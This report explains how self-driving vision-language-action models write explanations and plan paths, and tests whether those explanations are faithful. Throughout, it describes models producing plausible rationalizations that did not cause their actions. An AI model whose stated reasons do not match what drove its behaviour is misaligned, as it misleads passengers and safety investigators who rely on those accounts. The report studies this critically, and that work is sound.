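# Driving systems that explain their decisions or take instructions in natural language: how they work and what the evidence shows

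## What these driving systems are and where they came from

Some research models for self-driving cars take in video from the car's cameras, write a sentence or a paragraph about the scene and what the car should do, and plan the car's path for the next few seconds. Some also accept instructions in ordinary language. Developers present the text as an explanation of the car's actions, which earlier driving systems based on machine learning could not give.

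Suppose a driving model writes "a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk, so I will slow down" and then outputs a path on which the car brakes. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) uses this example and calls it a double promise, because it implies both that the pedestrian is the cause of the slowing and that the written reason helped to produce the path. Either claim can be true while the other is false. The network might plan the braking from the image of the pedestrian without using the sentence. Or the path might follow the sentence closely, but the model might have written the sentence because of the painted crosswalk and would have done so with nobody on it. A passenger who reads the sentence on a screen cannot tell these cases from the one in which both claims are true.

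### From camera images to a path

Automated driving long relied on a chain of separate components. One detects objects, another predicts how they will move, another plans a path, and a controller turns the path into steering and braking. Engineers can build and test each part alone, but a mistake in detection passes down the chain uncorrected. End-to-end driving replaces the chain with a single neural network that learns to drive from camera images, usually by training on recordings of human drivers. ALVINN, a network of the late 1980s, already steered a vehicle this way. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the development of these networks from ALVINN to the models of 2025 and lists the complaints that accumulated over that time: the networks are hard to interpret, they are fragile in situations that were rare in their training data,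 and they cannot take input in words.

Vision-language models (VLMs), neural networks that take images and text and produce text, looked like a remedy. A vision encoder turns each image into lists of numbers, and a language model processes these together with the prompt and generates its output one word or word fragment at a time. VLMs are trained on enormous collections of images and text, so they learn associations that driving data may lack. Jiang, Huang and colleagues give the example of the link between a siren and the duty to give way in *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*.

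A driving vision-language-action model, or driving VLA, extends a VLM to driving. It takes camera images, and often words, and produces both text and a planned path for the car. Hu and colleagues write the general recipe as *a = H(F(x))*. The VLM *F* processes the inputs *x*, and an "action head" *H* converts its output into an action *a* that the car can execute. In most designs the action is a trajectory, a series of timed positions called waypoints that specify where the car should be after half a second, after a second, and so on. Ordinary control software then works the steering and pedals so that the car follows the waypoints. A few models output steering, throttle and brake values directly.

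Most driving VLAs receive the car's speed, recent motion and route as well as camera images. Some papers call these additional inputs priors, but this report calls them car-state inputs. A network can sometimes use them to predict the car's motion without the images. For example, a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour on a straight road will nearly always be about 14 metres further on a second later. If the driver in a recording had already begun to brake, the network can continue the braking. In the crosswalk example, the car might therefore slow because its speed was already falling, rather than because the network responded to the pedestrian.

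### Open-loop tests, closed-loop tests and ADE

An open-loop test compares the model's planned trajectory with what a human driver did in a recording. The model never controls the car, so its plan doesn't affect the next image it sees. In a closed-loop test, the model's plan moves the car, in simulation or on a road, so errors can build up. If the plan drifts slightly left, so does the car, and the model has to recover from a position that a careful human driver may never have been in. Researchers run many more open-loop tests because these need only existing recordings. Closed-loop tests need a simulator, such as the widely used CARLA, or a real vehicle with someone ready to take over. Their scores reflect measures such as the share of the route the car completes and the number of collisions and traffic offences.

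The usual open-loop measure is the average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance in metres between matching waypoints of two trajectories. With *H* waypoints, and *d₁*, *d₂* and so on as the distances between the matching pairs,

ADE = (*d₁* + *d₂* + … + *d_H*) / *H*.

Suppose the human driver in a recording was 10, 20 and 30 metres straight ahead after one, two and three seconds. The model planned to be 9 metres ahead after one second, 18 metres ahead after two, and 26 metres ahead and 3 metres to the left after three. The planned and recorded positions are 1 metre, 2 metres and √(4² + 3²) = 5 metres apart, so the ADE is (1 + 2 + 5) / 3, or about 2.67 metres. Papers often report the last distance separately as the final displacement error.

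Real scores on everyday driving are smaller. For UniAD, a 2022 end-to-end model that writes no text, Hu and colleagues list errors of 0.44, 0.67 and 0.96 metres at one, two and three seconds, with a mean of 0.69 metres, on nuScenes, a set of recorded drives in Boston and Singapore. Scores also depend heavily on the time span. On a harder set of rare situations from the robotaxi company Waymo, one baseline model has an ADE of 1.32 metres over three seconds and 3.02 metres over five.

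ADE ignores the direction of an error. A plan that stays in its lane but falls 1, 2 and 5 metres behind the human driver scores 2.67 metres, and so does a plan that slides 1, 2 and 5 metres sideways into oncoming traffic. ADE also counts any departure from the recorded driver's choice as an error, although waiting behind a stopped van and passing it may both be fine. Manalu and colleagues avoid this problem by computing ADE between two trajectories from the same model, before and after a change to the text or the images. This measures how far the plan moved, not whether it was good.

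### Commentary, text before the path, and instructions

Language does three different jobs in these systems.

Commentary describes a decision that the driving system has already made. No part of the system uses the words, so changing them cannot change the driving. The commentary can still be right or wrong about the reason for a decision, such as why the car braked.

Many newer models generate a description and a reason first, then compute the trajectory with that text as one of the inputs. Papers call the text "reasoning", "chain of thought" or "chain of causation", though "explanation text" is a more neutral name. Because the text comes first, it can affect the trajectory. Whether it does depends on what the network learned in training, and a network that can plan well enough from images and car-state inputs has little need for the text.

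Instructions come from a person, who might tell the car to turn left at the next intersection or to overtake a truck when it is safe. The natural test is whether the car does as it was told, and an experimenter can vary the words at will. *LMDrive* (2024), which introduced an early model of this kind, suggests that besides choosing the route, a passenger could point out a small object that the car's perception system had missed.

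One model can both take instructions and explain its decisions. If told to turn left, it may write that it has to wait for an oncoming car and then plan a path that waits. An experiment that tests whether the model follows the instruction would not show whether the sentence about the oncoming car affected the path, so evidence that a model follows instructions is not evidence that its explanations affect its driving.

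### Early explainers, 2018 to 2023

Doubts about whether a driving system's stated reasons are its real ones predate driving VLAs. In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) distinguished introspective explanations, which draw on the driving network's internal state, from rationalizations, which justify its behaviour after the fact. They argued that either kind might make passengers more willing to accept the car, but that rationalizations are less useful to someone who wants to understand what causes the car's behaviour or to communicate with it.

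Kim and colleagues built the BDD-X dataset to provide examples of explanations for training a system that explains. It contains 6,984 dashcam videos of human driving, each about 40 seconds long, for a total of about 77 hours. Paid annotators who knew US traffic rules watched the videos as if they were driving instructors and wrote down what the driver did and, separately, why, for more than 26,000 actions. The annotators had no access to the drivers' thoughts, and Kim and colleagues say that the resulting "ground truth" is made of rationalizations.

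The reasons people give for driving actions are also rather stereotyped. The team had two annotators describe some of the same videos and scored the similarity of their wording with CIDEr, a measure of overlapping phrases. When both had described the action identically, their justifications scored about 201. A justification taken from a different video with the same action still scored about 137, so someone who knows only that a car stopped can write a fairly convincing reason for it.

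The driving network in the 2018 system took the latest four video frames and car-state inputs and predicted the car's acceleration and change of course. It divided the image into a grid and gave each cell an attention weight. The weights added up to one, and cells with higher weights contributed more to the prediction. A second network wrote the text, using the predicted acceleration and change of course along with image information. The team trained it only after freezing the driving network. In the terms used above, this text is commentary. Kim and colleagues built three versions, which differ in where the text network's attention comes from.

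| Version | Attention used for the text | Match with annotators' reasons (CIDEr-D) | Reasons judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly aligned | The driving network's own attention | 66.09 | 62.4% |
| Weakly aligned | Separate, but penalised for departing from the driving network's | 69.52 | 66.0% |
| Rationalization | Separate, with no such penalty | 61.99 | 64.0% |

The aligned versions scored higher on wording, but much of their advantage appeared only after the team pushed the driving network to concentrate its attention on fewer parts of the image. Without this step, the strongly aligned version scored 62.24 and the weakly aligned one 64.19, against 61.99 for the rationalization. Concentrating the attention also raised the error in predicted acceleration from 2.29 to 2.68 metres per second squared.

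The human ratings in the last column differ even less between versions. Judges rated 250 video intervals, so the gap between the weakly aligned version and the rationalization is only five intervals. The version with the tightest link to the driving network did worst. Kim and colleagues suspect that the driving network attends to places where a stop sign could have been, and that this confuses the text network. If they are right, a closer link to what the driving network uses can make an explanation look worse to people. The link was also looser than the word "introspective" suggests, because an attended region does not necessarily affect the output. An earlier method for filtering out regions without a causal effect had removed about 60 per cent of the strongly attended pixels, but Kim and colleagues left that step for future work.

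BDD-X has remained in use longer than the model it supported. *X-Blocks* (2026), a study of the language of driving explanations, uses it and calls it a benchmark dataset for the field.

The best-known commentary system came five years later from Wayve, a London company that develops end-to-end driving. *Robot car talk*, Wayve's September 2023 press release for its model LINGO-1, describes an "open-loop driving commentator" that could narrate a drive and answer questions such as "Why did you slow down?" Wayve trained it on images, driving data and commentary that its expert drivers spoke as they drove around London. This improved on BDD-X in one respect, because the drivers explained their own actions.

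Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, told Fortune that LINGO-1 was "not perfect". He said it was about 60 per cent as accurate as a human, and that this figure had doubled within a month (Prakash, 2023, *Microsoft-backed self-driving car startup Wayve might finally have an answer*). Prakash does not say how Wayve measured accuracy.

From the start, accounts of LINGO-1 overstated what it explained. The press release described the model as clarifying what affected "its driving decisions" and called it a vision-language-action model. The Decoder's *Knight Rider Lite* went further and reported that the text sat between perception and action. But LINGO-1 did not control the car, and the same article listed integrating it into the closed loop as a remaining challenge. A model trained on drivers' spoken commentary learns which reasons people give in which scenes. Those reasons may or may not be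 the factors that influence a separate driving network, and measuring the model's accuracy against human answers cannot show whether they are.

### Models that both write and drive

The two halves came together over 2024 and 2025. In their survey, Jiang and colleagues divide the development into four stages. In the first, language models described the scene while a conventional controller drove. In the second, planning systems produced text as an intermediate step, such as the readable waypoint "turn right in 20m". In the third, single networks turned camera input, and sometimes a command, into a trajectory. In the fourth, networks wrote out longer reasoning as they planned. The actual history was less orderly. For example, DriveGPT4, a 2023 model trained on BDD-X, output control signals as well as explanations, but Jiang and colleagues place it in the first stage.

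*LMDrive* took navigation instructions and drove in closed loop in simulation. Waymo's EMMA, also from 2024, output future waypoints as text, in the same stream as its descriptions of the scene. Wayve's successor model, LINGO-2, linked words to driving in closed loop and, according to Automotive World, was the first model of its kind tested on public roads. Three more models appeared in 2025. ORION keeps a compressed memory of past images, AutoVLA generates its reasoning and then its path as one sequence, and Alpamayo-R1, from the chip company NVIDIA, outputs its reason in a single sentence.

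Jiang and colleagues write that models of the latest stage "explain their intent". The models certainly produce sentences in the form of explanations, but it is harder to determine whether those sentences really explain the models' intent. Discussing that question requires some terms.

A faithful explanation reflects what actually produced the action. In the rest of this report, a rationalization is a plausible reason that played no part in producing the action. For example, an explanation that a car braked for a pedestrian at a crosswalk is a rationalization if the car would have braked just the same with the crosswalk empty, because its speed was already falling. Commentary on an action can be faithful if it names the true cause. Text that a model writes before planning its path usually comes with the further claim that the text helped determine the path.

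Consistency is a weaker property than faithfulness. An explanation is consistent if its content agrees with the trajectory, so "slow down" is consistent with a path that slows but not with one that holds its speed. An inconsistent explanation cannot be a faithful account of the path, but a consistent one may still not be faithful, since the text and the path can each derive from the same images, or the path from car-state inputs alone, and still agree. Accurate planning does not guarantee consistency either. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), the models with the lowest ADE were among the most likely to give reasons that did not fit their action. To test whether a consistent explanation is also faithful, researchers change one input or intermediate step, such as the pedestrian in the image or the sentence in the text, hold the rest fixed, and see what depends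 on it. These tests are called interventions.

Researchers using such methods on general language models have found that a model's written reasoning does not always mention what influenced its answer, and can be plausible without reflecting the computation behind it. They also caution, as Manalu and colleagues note in reviewing this work, that no single test settles whether reasoning is faithful. Comparable experiments on driving VLAs are recent. In those by Manalu and colleagues and in *CausalDriveBench* (2026), rewriting the explanation often changed the planned path only slightly or not at all.

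## How one model writes an explanation and plans a path

Whether a written reason can affect the planned path depends partly on the model's design, so this section follows one model, Alpamayo-R1, through a single decision. It is a good example because NVIDIA described its design and training data at length in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) and then released the model, and other researchers have since examined its internals.

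The model handles each decision as one sequence:

[images, past motion, reason, trajectory]

Each part can depend only on the parts before it. So the reason can depend on the images and the car's past motion, and the trajectory can depend on all three.

### From pixels to a sentence

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words that the network represents as lists of numbers. Alpamayo-R1 turns its other inputs into tokens too. Its vision encoder cuts a 448 × 280 pixel image into a 32 × 20 grid of squares, each 14 pixels wide, and then halves the grid in both directions, which leaves 16 × 10 = 160 tokens. At this rate, four frames from each of four cameras would take 2,560 tokens. NVIDIA also tested encoders that compress several cameras and frames together, and one used a twentieth as many tokens with no loss of accuracy in the planned trajectories.

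The car's past motion comes next. According to NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026), the images in version 1.5 of the model cover the last 0.4 seconds, while the motion history covers about 1.6 seconds, with 16 positions at ten per second. A short prompt follows. According to *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026), it instructs the model to output its reasoning about the driving and then the future trajectory.

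All of this goes into the backbone, a VLM called Cosmos-Reason that NVIDIA trained on 3.7 million questions and answers about physical scenes and then on further driving examples. The backbone writes the explanation one token at a time, with each token depending on all the earlier ones. In one of NVIDIA's examples, at an all-way stop, the model wrote that the car was stopping because of the stop sign and oncoming traffic and had to yield to a black SUV and a white pickup truck. Explanations are short, and NVIDIA assumed a length of 40 tokens when it measured the model's speed.

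The backbone's language decoder has 36 layers, and each layer computes a *key* and a *value* for every token, both of them lists of numbers. To process a later token, the layer computes a *query*, compares it with the keys of the earlier tokens, and mixes their values according to how well each key matches. For a query *q*, keys *kᵢ* and values *vᵢ*, the result is

Σ *wᵢ vᵢ*, with *wᵢ* proportional to exp(*q* · *kᵢ* / √*d*),

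where *d* is the length of the keys and the weights *wᵢ* add up to one. The model stores the keys and values so that it doesn't have to compute them again for each new token. Engineers call this store a key-value cache. Once the explanation is complete, the cache holds entries for the images, the past motion, the prompt and the explanation text.

### From noise to a trajectory

A smaller network, the "action expert", then plans the path. It outputs an acceleration *a* and a curvature *κ*, which measures how sharply the path bends, for each of 64 waypoints. At ten waypoints a second, the path covers 6.4 seconds.

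Simple equations for a moving vehicle convert these pairs into positions. From one waypoint to the next, with Δ*T* = 0.1 seconds, the speed *v*, the heading *θ* and the forward position *x* change to

*v′* = *v* + Δ*T* · *a*

*θ′* = *θ* + Δ*T* · *κ* · *v* + ½ Δ*T*² · *κ* · *a*

*x′* = *x* + ½ Δ*T* · (*v* cos *θ* + *v′* cos *θ′*)

The sideways position follows the same rule as *x*, with sines in place of cosines. For example, a car might be travelling straight ahead at 10 metres per second when the action expert outputs an acceleration of −2 metres per second squared and a curvature of 0.02, which is a bend with a radius of 50 metres. A tenth of a second later, the car is travelling at 9.8 metres per second. It has moved forward about 0.99 metres and turned 0.0198 radians, or about 1.1 degrees. NVIDIA first tried to predict positions directly, but noise in the recorded positions disrupted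 training. Predicting accelerations and curvatures also produces paths that a real car can follow.

The action expert finds the values by flow matching, a method that turns random noise into a plausible output in small steps. Write *A* for the full set of accelerations and curvatures in a human driver's recorded path, and *ε* for an equally long list of random numbers. In training, NVIDIA picks a time *t* between 0 and 1 and mixes the two:

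*Aₜ* = *t* · *A* + (1 − *t*) · *ε*

The mixture goes from pure noise at *t* = 0 to the driver's path at *t* = 1. The action expert receives the mixture, the time *t* and the backbone's cache, and learns to predict *A* − *ε*, the direction from the noise to the driver's path.

At run time there is no recorded path to aim for. The model draws fresh noise, predicts a direction, moves a fraction *δ* of the way along it, and repeats:

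*Aₜ₊δ* = *Aₜ* + *δ* · (predicted direction)

The default step size is *δ* = 0.1, so the model gets from *t* = 0 to *t* = 1 in ten steps. Suppose the right value for one acceleration is −2 and the noise is 1. The direction is −3, so an action expert that predicted it perfectly would subtract 0.3 at each step and reach −2 after the tenth. Real predictions are less exact because several paths may suit the scene. Even with the same explanation, a different draw of noise can lead to a different path, such as passing a stopped van rather than waiting behind it. Researchers measuring the effect of editing an explanation therefore have to keep the noise fixed, as *VLADriveBench* (2026) did in its checks on Alpamayo.

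NVIDIA compared flow matching with a version of the model that generates the trajectory as tokens, one after another. With flow matching, 97.4 per cent of trajectories stayed within a comfortable range of acceleration, compared with 44.1 per cent with tokens, although NVIDIA used only five denoising steps in this comparison.

During training, the backbone learns to produce trajectories as tokens. NVIDIA divides the range of each acceleration and curvature into equal bins and gives every bin its own token, so 64 waypoints with two values each become 128 tokens. These come after the explanation in the training sequence, and the backbone learns to predict them as it predicts words. NVIDIA argues that this couples the explanations tightly to the car's behaviour. At run time, however, the 128 tokens take too long to generate, so the car follows a trajectory from the action expert instead of one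 that the backbone writes after its explanation.

### How the trajectory can bypass the text

*Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* describes the explanation as "correctly reflected" in the trajectory that follows it. The design allows this but does not ensure it.

Each layer of the action expert reads the cache of the corresponding layer in the backbone, as Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) explain in *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs*. Its queries can match keys from any part of the sequence. If we leave aside the prompt and the action expert's own entries, each query returns a sum of three parts:

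Σ *wᵢ vᵢ* (images) + Σ *wᵢ vᵢ* (past motion) + Σ *wᵢ vᵢ* (explanation text)

When the attention weights on the explanation text are close to zero, the text has hardly any effect on the trajectory, however sensible it is. Rewriting the text doesn't change the keys and values for the images and past motion, because the backbone computes those before it generates the text. An action expert that relies on those keys and values can plan the same braking whether the text is "a pedestrian is crossing" or "the road is clear".

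Large weights on the text would not prove that the words matter. The backbone computes the entry for each word from everything earlier in the sequence, including the images. So the entry for "slow" may carry information about how far away the pedestrian is, and the action expert could use that without using the word itself.

How much the action expert uses the text depends on training. NVIDIA blocks the action expert's errors from adjusting the backbone, which weakens the link between text and path. After a poor trajectory, the action expert learns to use the cache better, but the backbone doesn't learn to write explanations that lead to better trajectories. However, the training explanations state the decision that the human driver went on to make, so using the text should reduce the action expert's errors when the images leave open whether the driver will pass a stopped van or wait. On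 an empty, straight road, the text adds nothing to what the images and past motion already show. *Alpamayo-R1* also describes a final training stage that rewards agreement between text and path. According to Manalu and colleagues, the published Alpamayo-R1 did not go through that kind of training, but version 1.5 did.

Kim, Son and colleagues looked for the parts of version 1.5 that each output depends on. Using 100 driving clips, they estimated how much removing each small unit of the backbone would change the error in the text or in the trajectory. In roughly the first 22 layers, mostly the same units mattered for both. In the later layers, the units that mattered for writing drew mainly on text tokens, while those that mattered for the trajectory still drew on images, text and past motion. Even at the explanation's tokens, the units that helped to write the next word were often not the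 ones that helped to plan. These estimates of which units matter don't show what would happen if the explanation were different.

The team wanted to shrink the model, and its cuts show that explanation and planning can be damaged separately. When the researchers kept only the units most important for the text, the model still wrote good explanations but planned worse trajectories. Keeping only the units most important for the trajectory damaged the explanations. With 24 per cent of the model removed, it drove about as well under the best rival methods as under the team's own, but those methods left it far worse at answering questions about driving scenes. With 30 per cent removed, the explanations collapsed and the driving got much worse under every method but the team's own. Kim, Son and colleagues attribute the worse driving to the collapse of the explanations. Another possibility is that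 the deeper cuts removed units that serve both purposes, which would worsen both the text and the driving without one causing the other.

### Other routes from the words to the wheels

*AutoVLA* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2025) has no separate action expert. It uses a single network that writes its reasoning and then continues the same sequence with action tokens, each of which stands for a small piece of movement. The explanation can affect the driving more directly than in Alpamayo-R1, because an action token can depend on it in the same way that the next word of a sentence depends on the words before it. But the images are in the sequence too, so an action token can depend on them instead. AutoVLA also switches between this mode and one without written reasoning, in which the network plans the whole path from its other inputs.

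Some models write even the waypoints as ordinary text. According to *ORION* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), these include Waymo's EMMA and OmniDrive, a 2024 model that first compresses the camera input. The explanation and the path then use the same vocabulary, and any influence of one on the other works through the same mechanism as in AutoVLA. Fu and colleagues object that language models are poor at numerical reasoning, and that a model that writes out a single path cannot represent the range of paths a human driver might choose.

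Their own model, ORION, puts a bottleneck between the language model and the planner. The language model describes the scene, reviews what happened earlier, analyses the situation and recommends an action. It then generates one special "planning token" *s*. In the notation of Fu and colleagues,

*s* ~ *p*(*s* | *xₛ*, *xₕ*, *x_q*, *xₐ*),

where *xₛ* and *xₕ* are compressed representations of the current scene and of its history, *x_q* is the user's instruction, and *xₐ* is the text of the model's answers. The planner receives the embedding of *s*, a single list of numbers, and turns it into six candidate trajectories, one for each navigation command in the simulator's repertoire.

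ORION's planner does not look at the images itself, so what it learns about them has to pass through the planning token. The language model can compute that token directly from *xₛ* and *xₕ*, so the path need not depend on the answers *xₐ*, and the formula would still hold if they contributed nothing. Unlike Alpamayo-R1, ORION lets the planner's errors adjust the language model. This encourages the language model to put useful information into the planning token, though that information need not come from anything it wrote.

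DriveVLM and Senna instead combine a slow VLM with a fast end-to-end planner that was not built around language. As Fu and colleagues describe them, DriveVLM's VLM proposes a rough trajectory at a low rate and the planner refines it, while Senna's VLM sends the planner a high-level command such as "turn left". Anyone can read Senna's command and change it to see what the planner does, but the planner does not receive the VLM's reasons for the command. If the VLM outputs a command to slow down because of a pedestrian, the planner receives only the command and can detect the pedestrian only from its own camera input. Fu and colleagues instead criticise these systems because the division makes it hard to train the VLM and the planner together.

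Many newer models use something other than sentences as the step between seeing and acting. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, a September 2026 survey by NVIDIA researchers, sort 130 methods into four families according to the form of that step:

| Family | Example of the intermediate step | Main weakness, according to the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Language | A description of the scene and a reason for the manoeuvre | Describes geometry and motion only indirectly |
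| Visual and spatial | A predicted future image, or a box around the critical object | Can be slow to produce or miss the real hazard |
| Latent | An internal simulation of how the scene will develop | People cannot read it |
| External | A retrieved traffic rule, a tool's output or a message from another car | Depends on sources that may be out of date or late |

The survey classifies each step by how the next part of the system uses it. A position that the model writes and reads back as words belongs to language, but if a program converts the same numbers into a box for the planner, the method belongs to the visual and spatial family. By this test, Senna's command matters more than the paragraph around it.

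Tang and colleagues consider language the easiest of the four to inspect and the most loosely tied to action. They point out that a rubbish bin and a stalled car are very different in meaning, but a driver must steer around both in the same way. They name rationalization as the core risk for models that, like ORION, describe a scene and then hand over to a planner. OneVL, one of the latent models in the survey, replaces written reasoning with six internal positions. It took 4.46 seconds, compared with 6.58 for the version that wrote its reasoning out. Latent reasoning may influence the path more directly than a sentence does, but a passenger or an investigator can't read it. Tang and colleagues ran no experiments of their own for the survey and don't claim that any family is more faithful than another.

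### Where the training explanations come from

A driving VLA needs examples to learn to write explanations. NVIDIA built the Chain of Causation dataset for Alpamayo-R1 from 700,000 video clips of human driving. It created a new dataset because it found three faults in earlier ones. Some explanations were too vague to imply any action, such as advice to be cautious. Others gave background conditions, such as sunny weather, as causes. Some referred to events that happened after the decision, because the annotators had watched the whole video.

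NVIDIA's remedy starts with choosing a keyframe, usually half a second before the car begins to brake, steer or otherwise change what it is doing. An annotator first watches the two seconds before the keyframe and notes anything that could influence the driver, such as a traffic light, a cyclist or a lane that is about to end. The annotator then watches the six seconds after the keyframe, which show the driver's decision. If the driving is illegal or unsafe, the annotator discards the clip. Otherwise, the annotator labels the first decision from a closed list of 15 and writes an explanation that uses only the causes noted earlier. A clip can have at most one decision about speed and one about steering.

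| Type | Decisions on NVIDIA's list |
|---|---|
| Speed | Keep to a target speed; follow the vehicle ahead; adjust to a curve, bump or other feature of the road; look for a gap before a merge or lane change; accelerate to overtake; yield to another road user; stop at a red light, stop line or similar control |
| Steering | Keep to the lane; merge or split onto another road; cross the lane line briefly to get around an obstacle; shift within the lane; change lanes; pull over; turn; abandon a manoeuvre |

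Another annotator checks each label, and experienced auditors review between 10 and 20 per cent of them. They check that every decision has at least one cause that was visible beforehand, or an explicit note that there was none, and that the reasoning is not circular. Annotators should also prefer the immediate cause to the background one. If a car stops third in the queue at a red light, for example, the label should give the stopped car ahead as the cause, not the light.

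Having people label hundreds of thousands of clips would cost too much, so NVIDIA aims for human-verified labels on about a tenth of the data and uses models for the rest. Simple rules place the keyframe where the car's motion changes, for example from steady speed to gentle braking. A VLM such as GPT-5 then receives the video and the car's trajectory, speed and manoeuvres, with instructions to identify the causes from the two seconds before the keyframe and the decision from the six seconds after it.

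NVIDIA also used GPT-5 to evaluate the labels, on 2,000 examples. GPT-5 answered true-or-false questions about the decision, whether the causes were present, and whether they accounted for the decision, rather than grading each explanation as a whole. It agreed with human evaluators 92 per cent of the time. On this measure, the structured explanations scored 132.8 per cent higher for causal relationships than free-form ones, or about 2.3 times as high. If the score has a maximum of 100 per cent, the free-form explanations scored at most 43 per cent.

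The 92 per cent figure is a reasonable argument for replacing human evaluators with GPT-5, but it does not show that the labels identify why the drivers acted as they did, because the human evaluators also had only the recordings to judge from. Part of the gain in causal score also comes from the design of the comparison, since the questions are about decisions and their causes, which the free-form explanations did not have to state.

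As with BDD-X, nobody asked the drivers for their reasons. An annotator who sees a car slow down near a pedestrian infers that the driver slowed for the pedestrian, but the driver may have been looking for a parking space. NVIDIA's preference for immediate causes is a convention for explaining a stop. Under it, the third driver in a queue at a traffic light stops because of the car ahead, but that driver may well have been watching the light.

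Alpamayo-R1 learns to imitate both the annotator's sentence and the driver's path. Even if the sentence is right about the driver, it does not explain how the network plans the path, and the network may do so in a way the sentence does not mention.

Two mismatches between the dataset and the model make this more likely. First, NVIDIA labels moments when a driver makes a clear decision, but Alpamayo-R1 writes an explanation every time it plans, including on uneventful stretches of road where there may be nothing to explain. Second, the annotators saw two seconds of video before the keyframe, whereas the published model receives 0.4 seconds. Suppose a cyclist disappears behind a van one second before the driver brakes. The annotator can correctly name the cyclist, but the cyclist is in none of the model's frames, so training on such examples teaches the model to mention cyclists that are not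 in its input.

### The Alpamayo models since 2025

NVIDIA has since extended Alpamayo-R1 into a family of models. The original became Alpamayo 1 in January 2026 and is now called Alpamayo 1 Nano, according to NVIDIA's August 2026 fact sheet, *LLM Info*. Alpamayo 1.5 followed in March 2026, with a newer backbone of 8.2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), an action expert of 2.3 billion, and 3 million explanations in its training data. It can also follow navigation instructions in words and answer questions about the scene.

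Alpamayo 2 Super, which NVIDIA released on August 4, 2026, has a backbone about four times as large, with 32 billion parameters, but an action expert of the same size. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026) reports that the model was trained on 115,000 hours of video and 3.7 million explanations. The model takes input from cameras covering all sides of the car, names high-level manoeuvres such as yielding, and can draw boxes around the objects it mentions. The boxes show a reviewer which pedestrian an answer refers to, but not whether that pedestrian affected the path. All three generations share the same basic design, in which a backbone writes the text and an action expert works from the backbone's internal representation.

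The published models are too large for a car. NVIDIA intends developers to run them in data centres and use them to train smaller models for vehicles. It also recommends using the explanations in safety work, for instance to tell whether a failure arose in perception, reasoning or path planning. That diagnosis depends on the explanations being faithful. If an explanation contained a mistake but the action expert braked too late because of the car's past motion, an investigator who trusted the explanation would blame the wrong part of the model. NVIDIA has published 2,077 human-verified explanations but keeps the millions in its training data private, so outsiders can inspect few of the examples from which the models learned to explain.

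Alpamayo 2 Super can also write explanations for new training data. It normally explains the path the car took, which is included in the recording. If the recording has no path, the procedure in NVIDIA's guide to the model is to have it plan one, feed that path back in as if the car had driven it, and then ask for the explanation. Because the explanation is written after the path is planned, it cannot have influenced the path. In NVIDIA's tests on 8,000 clips, a judge model scored the explanations 0.652 for similarity to expert annotations, against 0.450 for those of Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose VLM. This score measures only how plausible the explanations are. The guide lists the same two scores, also on 8,000 examples, for answering questions about a scene, so one pair may be a copying error.

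## Demonstrations in real cars

Writing an explanation before planning a path takes time, and the car keeps moving meanwhile. Developers have still put models that do this into real cars. Wayve announced road tests of LINGO-2 in April 2024, and NVIDIA reported driving a test car through city traffic with Alpamayo-R1 in 2025. In September 2026, three researchers let general-purpose VLMs steer a Toyota Corolla around a parking lot. The Corolla test was by far the slowest and most modest of the three, but it is the only one with a published record of every scored attempt, including failures.

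### LINGO-2 on public roads

LINGO-1, Wayve's earlier model, commented on driving that another system controlled. LINGO-2 produced both the commentary and the path that the car followed. Automotive World's *Driving with Language*, which carries Wayve's announcement, describes LINGO-2 as the first vision-language-action model tested on public roads. End-to-end networks, including Wayve's, had already driven on public roads for years, so Wayve's claim to novelty is only that one network generated words as well as a path while the car was moving.

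Wayve demonstrated the commentary on public roads, but it demonstrated instructions only in its simulator, Ghost Gym. In one example, the car approached the same junction several times and turned left, turned right or stopped at the give-way line, depending on the instruction it received. According to IoT World Today's *Language Model Enhances Road Navigation, Provides Commentary*, Wayve still wanted more real-world experiments and planned further research on whether it is safe to control a car's behaviour with language.

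IoT World Today also reports that the model first predicts a trajectory and then produces commentary, after which the car's controller carries out the next action. If so, the commentary could not have influenced the trajectory it accompanied, though it could have influenced later ones. But a one-sentence summary in a trade report is weak evidence of how a network works internally, and Wayve presented the model as linking language and action in both directions.

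Wayve illustrated its announcement with videos but did not report the distance driven, the number of times a safety driver took over or how often the commentary was right. Viewers could see that the commentary matched the scenes shown, but could not tell how Wayve had chosen those scenes.

### Alpamayo-R1 in city traffic

*Alpamayo-R1* describes NVIDIA's road test in one paragraph and one illustration. The company installed the model in a test vehicle, drove in urban areas, and reports that the car handled complex situations "without human intervention". In the illustration, the car stops at a red light at an intersection, waits, and turns after the light goes green, while the model writes a short explanation that fits what the car is doing.

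The paper does not give the city, route, distance, number of drives or time on the road. It also does not describe the person supervising the car or the conditions for taking over. The phrase about intervention could cover the whole test programme or only the situations that NVIDIA selected for description. In the second case, the safety driver could have taken over at other times, such as on the way to the intersection.

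The paper is more precise about speed. NVIDIA measured a delay of 99 milliseconds between the model's input and its planned trajectory, just inside the limit of 100 milliseconds that it treats as typical for automated driving. The delay has four parts:

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Turning images into tokens | 3.43 ms |
| Processing the input and filling the key-value cache | 16.54 ms |
| Writing an explanation of 40 tokens | 70 ms |
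| Planning the trajectory in five denoising steps | 8.75 ms |

The explanation accounts for about 70 per cent of the total time. A version of the model that planned a trajectory without writing an explanation took 29 milliseconds. NVIDIA also timed a version that wrote its explanation and then generated the trajectory as tokens, which took 312 milliseconds. The separate action expert described earlier avoids much of that delay.

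According to the paper's abstract, road tests confirmed the 99-millisecond latency. But the detailed timings come from a benchmark on an RTX 6000 Pro Blackwell, a workstation graphics card, and NVIDIA does not say that the test car used the same card. NVIDIA also does not give the size of the model it timed. The paper describes versions of Alpamayo-R1 with half a billion to 7 billion parameters, and a small version generates text much faster than a large one.

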